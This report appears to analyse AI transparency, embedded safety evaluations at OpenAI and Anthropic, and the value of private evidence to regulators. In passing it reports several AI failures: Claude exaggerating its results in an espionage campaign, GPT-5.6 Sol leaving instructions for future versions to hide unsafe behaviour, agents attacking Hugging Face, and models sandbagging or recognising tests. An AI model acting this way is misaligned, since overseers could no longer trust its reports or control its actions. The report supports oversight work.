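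Anthropic's records were not entirely reliable, because Claude often exaggerated its results to the attackers and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work. Counting successes from the transcripts alone would have given too high a total. Anthropic doesn't explain how it confirmed the successful intrusions.

The 80–90% figure is also hard to interpret. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude works for one to four hours and a person spends two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work, so the person accounts for about 1% to 14% of the time. Anthropic puts the human share of the whole effort at 10–20%. It may have counted something other than time, or included work such as building the attack system, but outsiders can't tell.

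They also had no way to check the speed of the attack. In its summary, Anthropic at first claimed "thousands of requests per second". A day later it corrected this to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

Many readers took the account on trust. The law firm Paul Weiss passed its main figures on to clients as Anthropic's. Security critics objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise (the internet addresses, domain names and file fingerprints that other organisations use to search their own systems for the same intruder). Anthropic also named no victims and gave no evidence for blaming China. File fingerprints would have been less useful because the attackers relied on common tools, but addresses and domains could have let another company confirm part of the account.

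Anthropic's September 2026 report includes indicators for several cases. For a network of fake dating apps, it lists domains, a server address and app names. In another case, Microsoft had already described how Russian hackers reached their victims through hotel Wi-Fi. Outsiders can therefore check more than they could in 2025, but they still cannot check how much Claude contributed. The National (2026) quotes a critic on X who complained that Anthropic's claims "cannot be verified" and that the media repeat them without asking meaningful questions.

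International assessments depend on the same material. Bengio and colleagues cite security analyses by AI companies for their finding that state-linked groups use AI in real cyberattacks. They also say that systematic data on the prevalence and severity of AI-enabled scams, fraud and similar harms remain limited.

### Cases that outsiders can partly check

Propaganda has to reach the public, so it leaves more traces than espionage. In August 2026, OpenAI linked a group of Russian ChatGPT users to a supposed think tank, the International Burke Institute. Fortune (2026) found that one of the institute's listed authors didn't know the site was using her name and that others had died before the institute was founded. An internet archive showed nothing on the site before October 2025. The institute rejected the accusation. Fortune's findings support the claim that the site was deceptive, but only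 OpenAI could link it to particular ChatGPT accounts.

In October, OpenAI described a Russian campaign in Latin America that tricked schools in Peru into holding events about a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) notes that a Peruvian outlet reported on one of the events. A Polish news story about it then drew a response from a member of the European Parliament.

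Much of OpenAI's other evidence came from reports the operatives used ChatGPT to write for their superiors. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* adds that the operatives also asked the model to find incidents they could take credit for, and that OpenAI couldn't corroborate all their claims. OpenAI did not disclose the number of accounts or say who ultimately ran the operation. More careful operatives would have written their reports elsewhere, so the cases that companies uncover probably overrepresent careless operatives.

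### What the companies cannot see

A developer has no record of what people do with an open-weight model on their own computers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user later had it edit status reports. These suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help and that the wider effort used locally run models. The Malian platform also runs on local models, so banning the account used to design it didn't shut it down.

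Groups also divide their work between different companies' models. In 2025, Anthropic exposed an influence operation. OpenAI needed Anthropic's report to link the operation to a group it had disrupted the year before. Until then, each company had seen only part of the group's activity.

Some customers have agreements under which the developer keeps no record of their conversations. The platform in the chikungunya case used such a service, and its users kept reaching Claude through it after Anthropic's first round of bans. A classifier may still block a request as it arrives, but investigators can't go back and read earlier conversations. Anthropic's sweep probably missed research done entirely through such services.

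The records also don't cover what happens outside the conversation. In one romance scam in Indonesia, the scammers' messages suggested that they dealt with hundreds of targets at a time and made thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI couldn't verify either claim. Outside evidence exists for another scam, in which fake law firms promised to recover victims' money, because the FBI and a firm the scammers impersonated had issued warnings.

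Anthropic had a similar problem with a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets. It has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon. It believes the group test-fired a rocket and the test failed, because within hours the users asked Claude why. They would have had less reason to mention a successful test.

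## Why developers withhold evidence and what outside evaluators are shown

Developers have good reasons to keep some evidence private. For example, naming the victims of the 2025 espionage campaign, as some critics wanted Anthropic to do, could have harmed them. Other reasons are weaker, and a reason that justifies withholding one kind of record may not justify withholding another.

### Which reasons fit which evidence

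Trade secrecy is a strong reason to withhold a scaling curve, a data mixture or a new training method, because a rival could copy them. When OpenAI published its pretraining losses, Pachocki acknowledged that they would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. OpenAI evidently considered this acceptable, and a loss figure doesn't reveal how the company achieved it. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* notes that outsiders can't verify the figures, because OpenAI calculated them on its own private code.

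Trade secrecy is a weak reason to withhold how many times staff ran a safety test or how many incidents they logged, since neither number would help a rival build a better model. Secrets also lose value over time. Under one contract excerpt in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the duty of confidentiality ends after two years, except for information that is still a trade secret.

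Security is a strong reason to withhold an unrepaired flaw, a working jailbreak or the blind spots of a monitoring system. It is a weaker reason to withhold test results, because a company can publish the share of attacks its monitor caught without explaining how the monitor works. If a model explains how to grow a pathogen before safeguards are added, the transcript is too dangerous to publish, but the model's score and the number of attempts are not. Users' privacy justifies withholding their conversations, so it applies mainly to usage data and misuse records. It rarely applies to test results, except when staff replay real user sessions as tests.

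Legal exposure is mostly a reason to withhold incident records. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general described the attack on Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A company facing such a lawsuit has a motive to share less with evaluators, because a court could order them to hand over what they have received. That motive is understandable, but the public has no reason to accept it as a justification. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers and evaluators agree in advance how they would respond to such an order.

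Protecting its reputation is a developer's weakest reason for withholding evidence. But embarrassing evidence often also contains confidential information, so a company can justify removing it on that ground. Only someone who has read the original can tell whether confidentiality or reputation was the deciding reason.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) conclude that publication alone can't give outsiders well-founded trust in AI developers, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. They want independent auditors to examine the private evidence and publish their conclusions, as financial auditors do. Whether that works for AI depends on what developers let the auditors see.

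### From a remote connection to a desk in the office

Most outside evaluators have tested models over a remote connection, often using the final checkpoint shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three objections to relying on such tests. Some of the worst harm could happen while the company uses the model internally, long before release. The risk also depends on the company's monitors and procedures, which a tester can't examine by sending prompts. The model may also recognise that it is being tested. Apollo adds that final-checkpoint testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

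Developers sometimes give outside evaluators versions of a model that customers never get. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave evaluators early checkpoints, and organisations testing biological and cyber risks tried the model both with and without its safeguards. Several evaluators could read the raw chain of thought, which can reveal that a model is underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also asked a panel of experts to test their own biological scenarios on a helpful-only model and judge how much it would help a novice. This access gives evaluators a better picture of the model's abilities, but not of how the company uses or supervises it.

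Evaluators have mostly had to learn about supervision by asking developers. METR, for example, received answers to a risk questionnaire about GPT-5.6 Sol. A questionnaire can cover a whole company, unlike any single test, but the company writes the answers.

Reviewers can do more if the company shows them how it ran its tests. Before releasing its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI tried to estimate the worst harm a malicious user could do by retraining them. Over several weeks it shared test transcripts and details of its method with outside reviewers, and changed the method in response to their advice. It then published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. OpenAI asked outsiders to review its experiments rather than repeat them because few organisations other than the major AI developers have the infrastructure and expertise to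 repeat them.

In an embedded assessment, an evaluator who notices something odd can look at the logs or ask the engineer responsible. Charnock and colleagues count METR's three weeks of attacks on Anthropic's agent monitoring in March 2026 as the first such assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. According to METR, an Anthropic employee initiated the project separately from the Frontier Risk Report. The second embedded assessment was the six-day investigation at OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues note that both were short, involved few evaluators and examined a narrow range of activity.

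Companies worry more about losing secrets when evaluators work on their premises. In October 2026, Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI worried that evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. Measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. But staff may speak less freely in front of a colleague, and an evaluator who sees only one company can't compare it with another. Charnock and colleagues also suggest cooling-off periods and keeping evaluators physically separate from unrelated operations.

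### The four assessments at OpenAI

In September, after Anthropic had committed to embedded evaluators, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI's evaluators would have "employee-like access". Later that month, OpenAI published four areas for assessors to examine and seven principles for their work, including time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations.

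The table below draws on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and descriptions quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) by Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi.

| Assessor | Task | Duration | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months, with six people | Selected models, checkpoints and training records, and authorised staff | Two reports, subject to redaction |
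| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run that existing tests may have missed | – | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Findings, subject to redaction |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected tests and many past transcripts | A report that covers only released models, subject to redaction |
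| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | – | OpenAI's internal models and training runs | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

METR has also preliminarily agreed to a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring.

Apollo's task follows from OpenAI's finding, reported in UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, that GPT-5.6 Sol had begun during training to leave instructions for future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo if sharing it would be technically infeasible, insecure or damaging to its intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold information just because it is unfavourable.

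OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for further access, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined. OpenAI must also approve Transluce's embedded staff. Transluce is taking no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Disputes can go as far as the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce says the pilot is "not comparable" to employee-like access, and plans a more complete assessment with OpenAI in early 2027.

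Other critics made the same comparison. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Those messages could matter a lot, because people often discuss a problem informally before anyone files a report. Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI had recently fired from a safety role, called Altman's September pledge "an awkward overpromise". He had been the company's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, so he knows the process well, but he may also have a grievance about being fired.

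Mother Jones objected that OpenAI approves many of the assessors' staff and chooses which employees they can speak to. It also found a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed in October. The magazine disclosed that its parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but OpenAI wrote the footnote itself. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements as voluntary work with credible partners but said they didn't meet Altman's pledge. He thought Goodfire's part looked a lot like contract work.

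OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects the relationships to deepen. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, called the access "deep" and said it covers the tools and models most important for judging safety claims. The critics are right about the pledge, but OpenAI is also offering much more than the remote testing most evaluators have had.

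A dispute over Apollo's access broke out within three weeks. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), drawing on TechCrunch, reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, accused OpenAI of not giving the promised access. He said the company had interpreted the whole scope of the assessment as part of a single model's training. OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access, and that the assessors had access to the company's largest training run, its transcripts and monitors, and staff, and could ask for more. Neither side publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused.

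The disagreement matters because one of the claims Apollo has to assess is that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' control. Apollo could disprove that claim with one clear counterexample from any part of training, but to support it, Apollo would need to see nearly all the training that might have created such an incentive. If a single harmful environment were equally likely to be anywhere in training, an assessor who saw a third of the training would miss it two times out of three. Nightingale's researchers expect Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. That report would still be useful to the public if Apollo explained what records it lacked, as its agreement allows.

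### What gets lost before publication

An assessor may learn things it can't publish. Apollo can use what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also means an employee's warning may reach the public only as a note that OpenAI would not confirm something.

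Transluce will test at least one internal-only model but can't publish results about it. If Transluce found deception in 5% of tests on a released model and 30% on the internal one, its public report could include the 5% but not the 30%, which would go only to the Safety and Security Committee with the full findings. Transluce can tell readers if a restriction meaningfully affected its conclusions, but it couldn't tell them the 30% figure.

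OpenAI's earlier terms were stricter. Contract excerpts it published in 2025 required evaluators to submit their work for written approval, and treated results from models not yet public, including unreleased versions of a model, as OpenAI's confidential information. Helpful-only versions normally stay unreleased, so evaluators under those terms could not publish results from them without OpenAI's permission, even after the main model was released. One excerpt also made the agreement's terms confidential. METR still needed OpenAI's approval for its post on GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026.

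For the Frontier Risk Report, METR obtained better terms from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It wrote a private report for each company, which then approved the non-public information METR could use. The companies had no right to approve the public text. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor changes in response.

Companies could also leave silently, so readers would not know if a fifth company had joined and dropped out. The companies that remain may not be representative of all those that started, because a company that expected an unflattering report would have had the strongest reason to leave.

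METR mentioned the companies' redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so readers weren't told that some interesting supporting details had been removed. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. That is normal editorial judgement, but METR says its need for good relations with the companies affected some of its choices, including which redactions to challenge. One reader commented below METR's summary that the evaluator depends more on this relationship than the company does on the evaluation.

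METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the Hugging Face attack, had a similar concern. Reuters reports that they changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report after feedback from OpenAI. They stood by their findings but said they had considered the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. Readers can't tell whether this led the investigators to soften their wording, because such changes aren't marked in the text as redactions are.

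Reuters also described negotiations over the new embedded assessments. In September, Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". Two people familiar with the talks said both companies were still seeking strict control over publication as recently as October 5. One of the two people said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have changed by October 8.

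Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides established a working relationship. OpenAI said that it did not seek to approve the full text of reports, that it normally redacted confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

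A company with a right of redaction can remove the evidence behind a conclusion but has to leave the conclusion, while a company with a right of approval can block the report. The first embedded evaluator Anthropic announced was Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture. If Anthropic counts Faculty as new, the exception for new evaluators could put Anthropic's first embedded assessment under stricter terms than OpenAI gave Transluce, which has editorial control subject to redactions.

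More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a public letter from evaluators that sets out minimum conditions, such as independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. The White House Accord, which the heads of leading AI companies signed in September, calls for independent evaluation but doesn't specify how it should work.

### When governments restrict access

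A developer willing to share a model may still withhold it because a government objects. The UK's AISI usually tests leading models before release, but it did not get early access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, which launched on September 1, 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chair that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access at release. UK officials who spoke to the Financial Times saw a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies.

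On September 22, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico's sources said the White House had asked both companies not to share these models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico this was the policy for every new frontier model. Neither company answered ITPro's questions, so the report of the request relies on anonymous sources. AISI said only that it continued to work closely with the US government and the companies.

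AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, and AISI's December results included GPT-6.2 Astra. The restriction therefore seems to give the United States first access rather than impose a lasting ban, at least for OpenAI's models. Even a short delay matters, because much of what the public knows about how Astra behaves without safeguards came from AISI. A scientific panel outside the United States could find that its best independent source had access to only some models, for reasons unrelated to their risk.

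### What a sound conclusion would require

Charnock and colleagues argue that embedded evaluators should have the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. They want them to cover at least three subjects:

- Whether the company's monitors cover the agent activity that matters, reliably flag harmful behaviour, and lead to a proper review.
- What the company prevents its agents from doing, and whether the agents can get round those restrictions.
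- Whether models behave as intended throughout their development, and whether today's training methods are likely to work on stronger models.

The company would grant any further request unless it gave the evaluator a specific reason for refusing. The assessments would be continuous, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. The company could redact sensitive information under a narrow rule, and the evaluator would state whether any redaction affected the conclusions. Serious unresolved problems would go to the board or another oversight body. These conditions are demanding, but inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

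By this standard, Transluce's pilot does well on reporting refused requests and giving its full findings to a board committee, but six weeks with selected tests falls well short of continuous access.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see even more, including the inside of models, training processes, how computing power is divided and records of safety decisions. They warn against judging a company from one component. An evaluator who tested a monitor and found it excellent could still be wrong about the company's overall safety if a large share of its agents ran outside the monitor's coverage, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. They also want conclusions to expire when the underlying facts change, because a sound verdict can become misleading within days.

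A January 2026 proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels to show readers how much confidence an audit deserves. Level 1, the best practice at the time, relies heavily on information from the company and mostly concerns a particular system. The proposal recommends Level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At Level 2, auditors would see more private information, depend less on the company's statements and judge risk across the whole organisation. The November assessments at OpenAI involved more access than Level 1, but each was too narrow to support a verdict on the whole company.

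At Level 4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues say Levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Their co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain work from wider auditing. But their proposal includes safeguards against auditors' conflicts of interest, such as disclosure of financial ties, alternatives to having companies pay their auditors, and a body to oversee the auditors.

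Some laws already require outside scrutiny. Illinois's SB 315, cited by Charnock and colleagues, requires large frontier developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with the law's section on safety frameworks. Such an audit can establish whether a company did what the law requires, but it might not reveal a danger that the company's own framework did not anticipate.

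## How to weigh one gap against another

An evaluator with six weeks inside a company, or a legislature that can pass only one new reporting duty, has to choose which private records to ask for first. Four questions help with the choice:

- Would the evidence change anyone's judgement?
- Is there a proxy, a public measure that can stand in for it, and how large is the proxy's error?
- How soon will the evidence become public anyway?
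- How reliable is the evidence even to the company that holds it?

The first question matters most. If a record would leave every decision as it was, the answers to the other three make no difference.

### What a piece of evidence is worth

Decision theorists measure the usefulness of evidence by its value of information, the amount by which it lowers a decision-maker's expected loss. Suppose a regulator must decide whether to restrict a new model that has a 5% chance of being dangerous. Leaving a dangerous model unrestricted costs 10 units, restricting a harmless one costs 1, and the other two outcomes cost nothing. Without more evidence, the expected losses are

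never restrict: 0.05 × 10 = 0.50

always restrict: 0.95 × 1 = 0.95

so the regulator should leave the model alone. The two costs are a simple version of what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while governments that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

Now suppose the company shares a private test that flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones. If the regulator restricts only the models it flags, the expected loss is

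0.05 × 0.20 × 10 + 0.95 × 0.10 × 1 = 0.195

or about 0.2. The test is worth about 0.3, the difference between 0.50 and 0.195.

Another test flags 50% of dangerous models and 45% of harmless ones, so a flag raises the chance of danger only from 5% to 5.5%. Restricting a model makes sense only when that chance is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. The regulator should therefore not restrict the model, whatever the result. The test has no value for this decision, even if the company considers it a trade secret.

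The value also depends on what the regulator already believes and on the cost of a missed danger. A regulator who puts the chance of danger at 0.5% would ignore even the better test, because a flag would raise the chance to only about 4%. One who puts it at 50% would restrict the model whatever the test showed. If a missed danger cost 100, the threshold for restricting a model would fall to 1%. The regulator would then restrict every model, because even those the better test cleared would still have a 1.2% chance of being dangerous.

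After METR's report on Anthropic in November, thezvi made only minor changes to his expectations because he had already expected fast progress. He says Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial one, so they learned more from METR's estimate of about 2 times.

The other three questions can be worked into the same example:

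- Suppose the regulator already has a public test that flags 60% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones. Using it brings the loss down to 0.39, so replacing it with the private test saves only about 0.2 more.
- Suppose the company will publish the private result in three months, and the harm would build up evenly over a year. Seeing the result now is worth only a quarter as much, about 0.08. If all the harm could come in the first week, early access would keep its full value.
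- Suppose half of the dangerous models that the private test would have caught recognise it and behave well. The test then catches 40% of dangerous models, and its value falls from about 0.3 to about 0.1.

### The evidence behind five questions

Nobody has real figures for these probabilities and costs, but the four tests can still separate the kinds of evidence that companies hold.

| Question | Private evidence | Would it change a judgement? | Public proxy and its error | Time until public | Reliability to its owner |
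|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What models can do now | Behaviour before safeguards | Yes, for dangerous skills | Tests of the released product, which can be many times too low | At release or months later, if ever | Fair, unless the model underperforms on purpose |
| | Records behind test results | Mainly in close cases | System cards, with an error readers can't estimate | Mostly never | Fair, but weakened by cheating and test awareness |
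| | Unreleased models | Yes, if one is far above the trend | Best released model, 2 to 5 points low on Epoch AI's index if progress is smooth | Six weeks to four months, or never | Good for scores |
| Risk from misuse | Misuse records | For particular groups, rarely for the total | Threat reports and ban counts, with unknown error | Months, for selected cases | Poor, because nobody knows what the filters miss |
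| | Training-data filters | Yes, if someone steals the weights | Refusals, which look the same with or without filtering | Rarely | Good on what staff removed, weaker on the effect |
| Risk from the company's own agents | Incidents and near misses | Yes | Victims' reports and news counts, which miss most internal events | Days to eight months, if ever | Fair, since staff overlook some |
| | Training environments | Yes | None | Rarely | Fair, since reviewers make mistakes |
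| Pace of progress | Training compute | Less than it used to | Outside estimates, which may be off by a factor of 3 to 30 | Often never | Good |
| | Forecasts and pretraining loss | Yes, for planning ahead | Capability indexes, which can miss a change in pretraining | About nine months for OpenAI's 2026 acceleration | Good for loss, poor for abilities |
| | AI's share of research | Yes, near a safety threshold | Speed-up in published scores, 1.7 times against 1.9 with unreleased models | Weeks or months, in part | Poor |
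| Effects on work | Usage data | Yes, if linked to payrolls | Surveys and payrolls, which don't show who used AI for what | Shares within months, volumes rarely | Good on use, poor on results |

For ordinary skills, the public proxy works fairly well. A normal release lag would hide two to five points on a capability index, which is less than the gap between OpenAI's o1 and o3. The proxy is much worse for dangerous skills, which refusals can hide. AISI's Zero Energy result (see the section on behaviour before safeguards) changed a judgement because the institute had expected every 2026 model to fail. The number of attempts behind a score matters much more when a model is close to a threshold, as when OpenAI decided that GPT-5.6 Sol was not yet Critical in cybersecurity.

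A regulator interested in misuse would get a better estimate of the risk from the calculation at the end of the section on behaviour before safeguards than from the companies' own misuse records. To do that calculation, outsiders mainly lack the model's score with its safeguards off. The misuse records are more useful for studying particular groups than for estimating the total because, as the section on misuse explains, a company can't count the cases its classifiers missed. The records of data filtering matter mainly if the weights leak.

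The public has the least evidence for judging a company's own agents. The company's records are imperfect too, since OpenAI missed warnings before the Hugging Face attack. But such evidence can change what companies do. As the section on incidents describes, OpenAI's admission led to a search at Anthropic and pauses at both companies. Evidence about training environments is nearly as important, because it can help explain why agents misbehave, and no public measure replaces it.

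### What private evidence added on the pace of progress

Outsiders can partly check how much private evidence adds on this question, because METR used it in a public estimate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.7 times, and that METR got 1.9 because it included newer, unreleased models. The private scores therefore raised the estimate by about 12%.

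METR's choice of method made more difference. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis choices, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR suggested that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

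Private evidence could help explain why progress sped up and help predict whether it will continue, which a list of scores can't do. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but Infobae reports that METR wasn't confident in this conclusion and that its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment.

Some private figures are weaker evidence than public ones. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express) describes informal polls in which staff using Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR called the polls very weak evidence, because staff answered with little effort and a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor. In May, METR (2026) had similarly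 criticised the staff survey described in the section on AI-run research.

Public proxies can mislead too. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) uses revenue, which people outside the companies can follow. The combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in 2026. Todd points out that OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold, so the total speeds up as Anthropic's share grows. If a company with 90% of the revenue grows 3.5-fold a year and its rival grows 10-fold, combined growth is 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, although neither company has sped up.

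Training compute is less useful than it was, for the reasons given in the section on compute, so the large errors in outside estimates of it matter less. Pretraining loss is more useful because it can show a change before anyone outside can test a product.

A delay of a few months matters little for usage data, unlike the other kinds of evidence, because decisions about retraining or unemployment benefits take years. Evidence of why young workers in exposed jobs have fallen behind could change a judgement, but it would require the linked records described in the section on usage data.

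### How others rank the gaps

The section on unreleased models lists the four disclosures that Charnock and colleagues put first, such as what safeguards internal models have. They chose items that offer significant benefit at little burden or risk to the company, whereas the four tests consider only how useful the evidence is. The share of computing power that goes to internal models could reveal a lot about the pace of progress, but it isn't among their first four. They gave still lower priority to the number of internal deployments, how long each has run, and the length of tasks the models do.

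The later paper on embedded assessments by Charnock and colleagues recommends starting with agent monitoring, agent permissions and model alignment, partly because outsiders can hardly examine these without employee-like access. In other words, outsiders have no good proxy for them. The table supports starting with these three areas.

For its Frontier Risk Report, METR asked four companies about the abilities, use and monitoring of their internal models and about the pace of progress. These topics were suited to assessing the risk of agents running without permission, but they would be a poor guide for someone worried about fraud or jobs, which the exercise was not meant to address.

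Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four categories of risk: misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. The last two fall partly outside the five questions in the table. A company's record of attempts to steal its models, for example, could change a judgement about almost every other risk, since a thief would escape most of the company's safeguards.

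Advocates of earlier disclosure care most about time to prepare. Transformer argued in 2025 that if a company finds its model can explain new routes to biological weapons, biosecurity experts and officials need to know immediately. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI governance researcher, and Dean Ball, who later advised the White House, argued that careful regulation is impossible if the public and even many experts have no idea what companies are building.

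More recently, these arguments have centred on pretraining loss. When OpenAI published its figures, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* noted that equivalent figures weren't available from other labs. thezvi quotes Nathan Calvin, who suspected that METR's unredacted report contained Anthropic's figures and argued that they couldn't be very commercially sensitive, since OpenAI had chosen to publish its own. Anthropic has since published its curve, which supports his argument.

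A loss figure changes a decision only if somebody has agreed what to do when it reaches a certain level. Until developers accept limits like those Jakub Pachocki proposed when OpenAI published its series, the figure mainly helps people revise their expectations.

### The case that science matters more than secrecy

A sceptic can accept everything above and still think outsiders should worry less about secrecy. Companies usually release their best models within months, after which anyone can test them, and benchmarks show most of the improvement. Some secrets leak or become public for commercial reasons. Learning the rest a little earlier would have real drawbacks for the public. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic, quoted by ETV Bharat, said that revealing what drives Anthropic's speed-up risked giving others "a roadmap" to go faster.

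The sceptic's better argument is that the companies don't know the answers either. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's assessors spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 people. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR called its access to internal data "unprecedented", yet its staff still disagreed. Their estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.3 to 3 times, a far wider spread than the difference between the figures with and without unreleased models.

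This problem predates the present dispute. In 2025, Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued that nobody knew how fast AI was improving, because models soon did so well on each benchmark that researchers had to replace it with one whose scores weren't comparable. By 2018, language models were beating people on a reading-comprehension test but still useless for most tasks. Access to the developers' files wouldn't have solved these measurement problems.

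The forecasts have the same weakness. Pachocki does not know which abilities will appear at the next level of loss, and he expects the main ways of checking a model's alignment to work less well as models improve. If models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, as Bengio and colleagues report, a regulator who had every transcript could still miss a dangerous ability.

The sceptic is mostly right about the pace of progress and about ordinary skills. On these questions, better measurement would probably help more than earlier access to the same benchmark scores. The sceptic's argument is much weaker for agents inside a company. The attack on Hugging Face lasted two and a half days, so a report or a product release months later could not have helped prevent it. Quick release is also less dependable than it was, since OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic never put Mythos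 Preview on general sale.

Secrecy also makes the scientific problem harder to solve. Outside researchers can suggest better experiments but often can't run them. Experiments like Anthropic's on flawed environments, for example, need private models and training records. Companies also can't easily check whether their findings hold for rivals' models.

Sharing access could help even while every available test is poor. In the regulator's example, a test that catches 40% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones leaves an expected loss of about 0.40. A second team could run an equally poor test that makes independent mistakes. If the regulator restricts any model that either test flags, the two tests together catch 64% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 19% of harmless ones. The loss falls to 0.36, and the evidence is worth about a third more. If the model recognises both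 tests, though, the second would add much less, and the teams would need a better kind of test.
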